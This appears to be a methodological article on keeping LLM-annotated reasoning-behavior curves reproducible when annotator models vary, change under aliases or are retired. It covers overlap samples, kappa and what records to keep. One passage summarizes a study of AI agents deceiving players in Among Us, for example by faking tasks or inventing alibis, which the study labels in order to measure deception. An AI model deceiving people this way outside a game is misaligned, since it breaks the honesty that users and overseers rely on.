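The main practical obstacle is the time people spend labeling. Labeling 200 traces from each of ten checkpoints means reading 2,000 traces, or twice as much reading if two people label each one. People can label several behaviors in one reading, but a behavior that occurs in 2% of traces will appear in only about four of every 200. Tracking more behaviors also increases the chance of a false finding. If none of 20 behaviors changed, we would still expect about one of their 95% intervals to exclude zero.

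*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses how to divide a limited number of human labels among many questions. In plain prediction-powered inference, the uncertainty from the human-labeled sample depends on how much the difference between human and model labels varies from item to item. Behaviors that the model nearly always labels correctly therefore need fewer human labels. Researchers who can't correct every checkpoint should mark the uncorrected points on the curve.

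## Can the labels be reproduced when the annotator model changes?

Researchers who extend a behavior curve a year later may find that the annotator now labels the same traces differently. A model can give different answers each time it runs. Its provider can also replace the model without changing its name, or retire it, which forces researchers to switch. Repeated runs of one model mostly add small random differences, but a different model can shift the whole curve.

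### Running the same annotator twice

In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) had GPT-5-mini sort every token in 1,000 solutions to grade-school math problems into six categories, such as symbolic arithmetic, narration and grammatical filler, then repeated the labeling with the same prompt. On average, more than 90% of the tokens in a solution received the same category both times, and the median was 92%. They also report agreement above 97% for 90% of the solutions, which can't be right if the median is 92%.

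In a typical solution, about one token in twelve changed category. Many tokens, such as digits and equals signs, are easy to categorize because they are nearly always arithmetic. Labels that depend on a passage's purpose, such as verification, could be less stable.

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make labels repeatable. GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting, and hosted models that do have one can still vary in their output at 0. A model scores each possible next token by adding up many numbers, and the computer rounds along the way, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Hosting services process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch or the type of chip can change the order.

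The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. Labels are most likely to change in borderline cases, where "yes" and "no" have almost equal scores and a tiny difference can decide between them. If the annotator explains its reasoning before giving a label, a tiny difference can also change a word early in the explanation and lead to a different label.

These changes add little noise to a behavior curve. Since both runs use the same model, a label is as likely to appear on the second run as to disappear. If 8% of the labels change in a sample of 200 traces, the gains and losses among those 16 changes would typically differ by about four traces, or two percentage points. With 5,000 traces, the typical difference is 0.4 points. Researchers can measure this variation by labeling a sample several times.

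### The same name, a different model

A model's name can be a dated snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, which refers to one version, or an alias, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, notes that `gpt-4-turbo-preview` pointed to `gpt-4-0125-preview`. A script that uses an alias can therefore switch annotators partway through a project without anyone editing it.

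The best-known evidence that versions of the same model differ is a 2023 paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

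Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version called almost any number prime and the June version called almost any number composite, so neither was checking whether a number was prime. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly.

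These objections are convincing, but both changes would still be serious in an annotator. If the model went from nearly always answering "yes" to nearly always "no", a behavior would seem to vanish. New formatting marks could make a parser fail, and if the parser records failures as zeros, the behavior's measured frequency would also fall.

The study compared two dated snapshots, so it doesn't show that a single snapshot changes over time. Nobody can now repeat the study through OpenAI's standard service. The company shut down the March version in March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for October 23. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut down older GPT-4 versions in October as planned.

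Outsiders can test whether a hosted model has changed, even though they can't inspect it. A lab could keep 300 traces as a control set and relabel them whenever it labels a new checkpoint. If 8% of the labels normally change between runs, the lab should expect about 24 changes, with roughly as many traces gaining the label as losing it. A split of 20 to 4 or more uneven would occur by chance less than twice in 1,000 tests, so it would be strong evidence that the annotator had changed.

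### When the provider retires the model

The early behavior studies used two annotator models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are still available in early December 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini and the two remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. It had scheduled the oldest GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, for shutdown in October 2026. If a paper names its annotator only as "GPT-4o", readers can't be sure which of the three snapshots it used.

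News reports can add to the confusion about whether a model is still available. eWEEK's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) described a February retirement that affected only the ChatGPT app. GPT-4o remained available through the API, the programming interface researchers normally use to call models.

Providers are also retiring several newer annotator models. The dates for Claude and Gemini below come from oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list compiled from the providers' pages and last updated on November 29.

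| Annotator | Some studies that used it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Gandhi and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Available until January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o | Zeng and colleagues | Two snapshots available until January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Shao and colleagues | Available until January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Long and colleagues | Available until December 11, 2026 |
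| GPT-5 mini | Singh and Hakkani-Tür | Available until December 11, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Erata and colleagues | Shutdown due on November 30, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jin and colleagues | Calls due to go to another model from December 1, 2026 |

The Gemini entry is the most dangerous for a behavior curve because requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash were due to go automatically to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A labeling script would keep running and could label the remaining checkpoints with a different annotator. If a model is removed without a redirect, the script fails and the researcher notices.

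Researchers may also have less time to prepare than they expect. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Shutting down a model also removes the versions that customers fine-tuned on their own examples.

Two labs could both follow the provider's advice on replacements and still choose different annotators if they followed it at different times. *Clarification needed*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a version of OpenAI's list of recommended replacements that gives GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. Other versions of the list recommend GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

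### How closely do two annotators agree?

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) compares labels from GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword list for the same steps in solutions to math problems. Each method labeled every step as reflection, backtracking or other. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of the steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%.

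The task may have made agreement easier. The prompt gave the language models one step at a time, without the earlier steps, so they had to rely heavily on wording. The keyword list, which included "wait" for reflection and "alternatively" for backtracking, also relied on wording. The models might agree less often if they had to judge what a step does within a whole trace.

Even 94% agreement allows a large difference for a rare behavior. Suppose an old annotator labels backtracking in 50 of 1,000 steps, or 5%, and a new one disagrees with it about backtracking on 60 steps. The effect on the measured rate depends on the direction of those disagreements:

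| What the new annotator does | Old rate | New rate | Steps both label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 60 labels | 5% | 11% | 50 | 0.60 |
| Adds 30 and drops 30 | 5% | 5% | 20 | 0.37 |
| Adds 10 and drops 50 | 5% | 1% | 0 | −0.02 |

Raw agreement is 94% in every row. In the first row, the measured rate rises by six percentage points, the largest shift possible with 6% disagreement. That row also has the highest kappa, so a good kappa does not rule out a large shift. In the second row, the rates match exactly, although the annotators mostly apply the label to different steps.

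The first row shows why a single curve should not combine labels from two annotators unless both have labeled a shared sample. If the old annotator labeled the first half of a training run and the new one labeled the second half, backtracking would appear to jump from 5% to 11% in the middle. A reader would probably attribute the jump to training, but without a shared sample, nobody could tell whether the cause was training or the change of annotator.

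When the same model labels the traces twice, the two runs disagree in both directions equally often on average, so a larger sample reduces the effect of the disagreements. Two different models may disagree mostly in one direction, in which case a larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain.

### Open-weight annotators

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can keep a copy and run it after the developer has replaced it. Zhao and colleagues used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to label their agent steps. They constrained its output so that every label was a valid category and every quote appeared word for word in the step. This prevents many parsing problems, but the model's labels agreed poorly with a human annotator's.

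Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, chose an open model as their annotator partly for reproducibility, because they wanted one that would not disappear or change without notice. They studied deception by AI agents playing Among Us, a game in which hidden "imposters" try to eliminate the other players, using a codebook of 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as faking a task or inventing an alibi. They compared five models' labels with human labels before choosing Qwen3.6-27B.

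| Annotator | Weights | Kappa, 48 games played by GPT-4.1 mini | Kappa, 2 games played by Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 0.709 | 0.623 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.609 | 0.315 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0.552 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.547 | 0.440 |
| Two people | | 0.792 | 0.827 |

On this task, the open model did at least as well as the two closed ones. But OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and a closed model might do better on other behaviors. The comparison also shows that an annotator's agreement with people can depend on which model wrote the text. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the games that Qwen played, though two games are too few to give a reliable estimate.

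An open model is usually the better choice for a curve that a lab expects to extend for years, provided it agrees with people nearly as well as the best closed model does. If the closed model is clearly more accurate, the lab can use it for the main result and also label the same traces with an open model, which gives later researchers a second curve they can extend.

Open weights don't guarantee identical labels, because a company that hosts an open model can change the chips, the software or the numerical precision of the weights. Ahn and colleagues used OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hosting companies, for the models playing the game. To control the annotator fully, researchers need to run their own copy of the weights and record the software and precision they used. They may still see small differences if they process the traces in different batches.

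### What to keep

Saved records let other researchers check old labels after the annotator has gone. The most useful are:

| Keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| The complete traces, with problem and checkpoint numbers | A new annotator can label the same text. |
| The full prompt and codebook, including examples | A small change in wording can change the labels. |
| The annotator's raw answers | Researchers can correct a parsing error without running the model again. |
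| The dated model name, or a copy of the weights | An alias may later refer to another model. |
| The date of every call, and all settings | A sudden shift may coincide with a provider's update. |
| The parser's code | It shows how the parser treated missing or badly formatted labels. |

Researchers should store these records themselves. OpenAI scheduled prompts saved on its platform for shutdown on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own code. Missing outputs are even harder to replace. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked for archived outputs from a GPT-3.5 snapshot but had received no replies by mid-November.

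### Joining old labels to new ones

If a lab has saved its traces, the cleanest solution is to relabel every checkpoint with the new annotator. The whole curve then comes from one annotator, and the lab can compare it with the old labels to see whether the trend depends on the annotator. Relabeling may cost too much for a collection as large as the million or so steps that Zhao and colleagues labeled. In that case, the lab can have both annotators label a random sample of the traces, called an overlap sample.

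OpenAI similarly advises its customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs before switching. For a behavior curve, the sample needs to include traces from every checkpoint the lab wants to convert, because the gap between annotators may change as the labeled model's writing changes.

Suppose the old annotator found verification in 20% of 5,000 traces from one checkpoint, and both annotators label 300 of them:

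| | New: verification | New: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old: verification** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| **Old: none** | 24 | 216 | 240 |
| **Total** | 78 | 222 | 300 |

The lab can estimate what the new annotator would have reported for all 5,000 traces:

new rate = old rate + (labels only from new − labels only from old) / traces in the overlap

Here the new rate is 20% + (24 − 6) / 300 = 26%. This is the prediction-powered inference formula with the new annotator in place of the human. The 95% interval is about ±3.7 percentage points. Model labels are cheaper than human labels, so the lab could afford a larger overlap. An overlap of 3,000 traces would narrow the interval to about ±1.6 points.

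The result estimates the rate the new annotator would produce, which may be less accurate than the old rate. To find out which annotator is better, people also need to label some of the overlap sample.

When the old annotator is no longer available, a lab can still create an overlap sample by having the new annotator label the saved traces and comparing its labels with the saved ones, but it can't get the old annotator's labels for new traces. Researchers still use GPT-4o to produce behavior curves, as in *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who wants to compare a new training run with those curves should have GPT-4o label a sample of the run's traces before January 14, 2027.

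Changing the annotator model matters much less if humans label a random sample of traces from every checkpoint. The correction in the previous section then estimates the rate that human annotators would report, whichever model supplied the other labels. A lab could therefore use two annotator models on one curve, as long as it calculated each checkpoint's correction using the model that labeled that checkpoint. The intervals would probably be wider at the checkpoints labeled by the weaker model.
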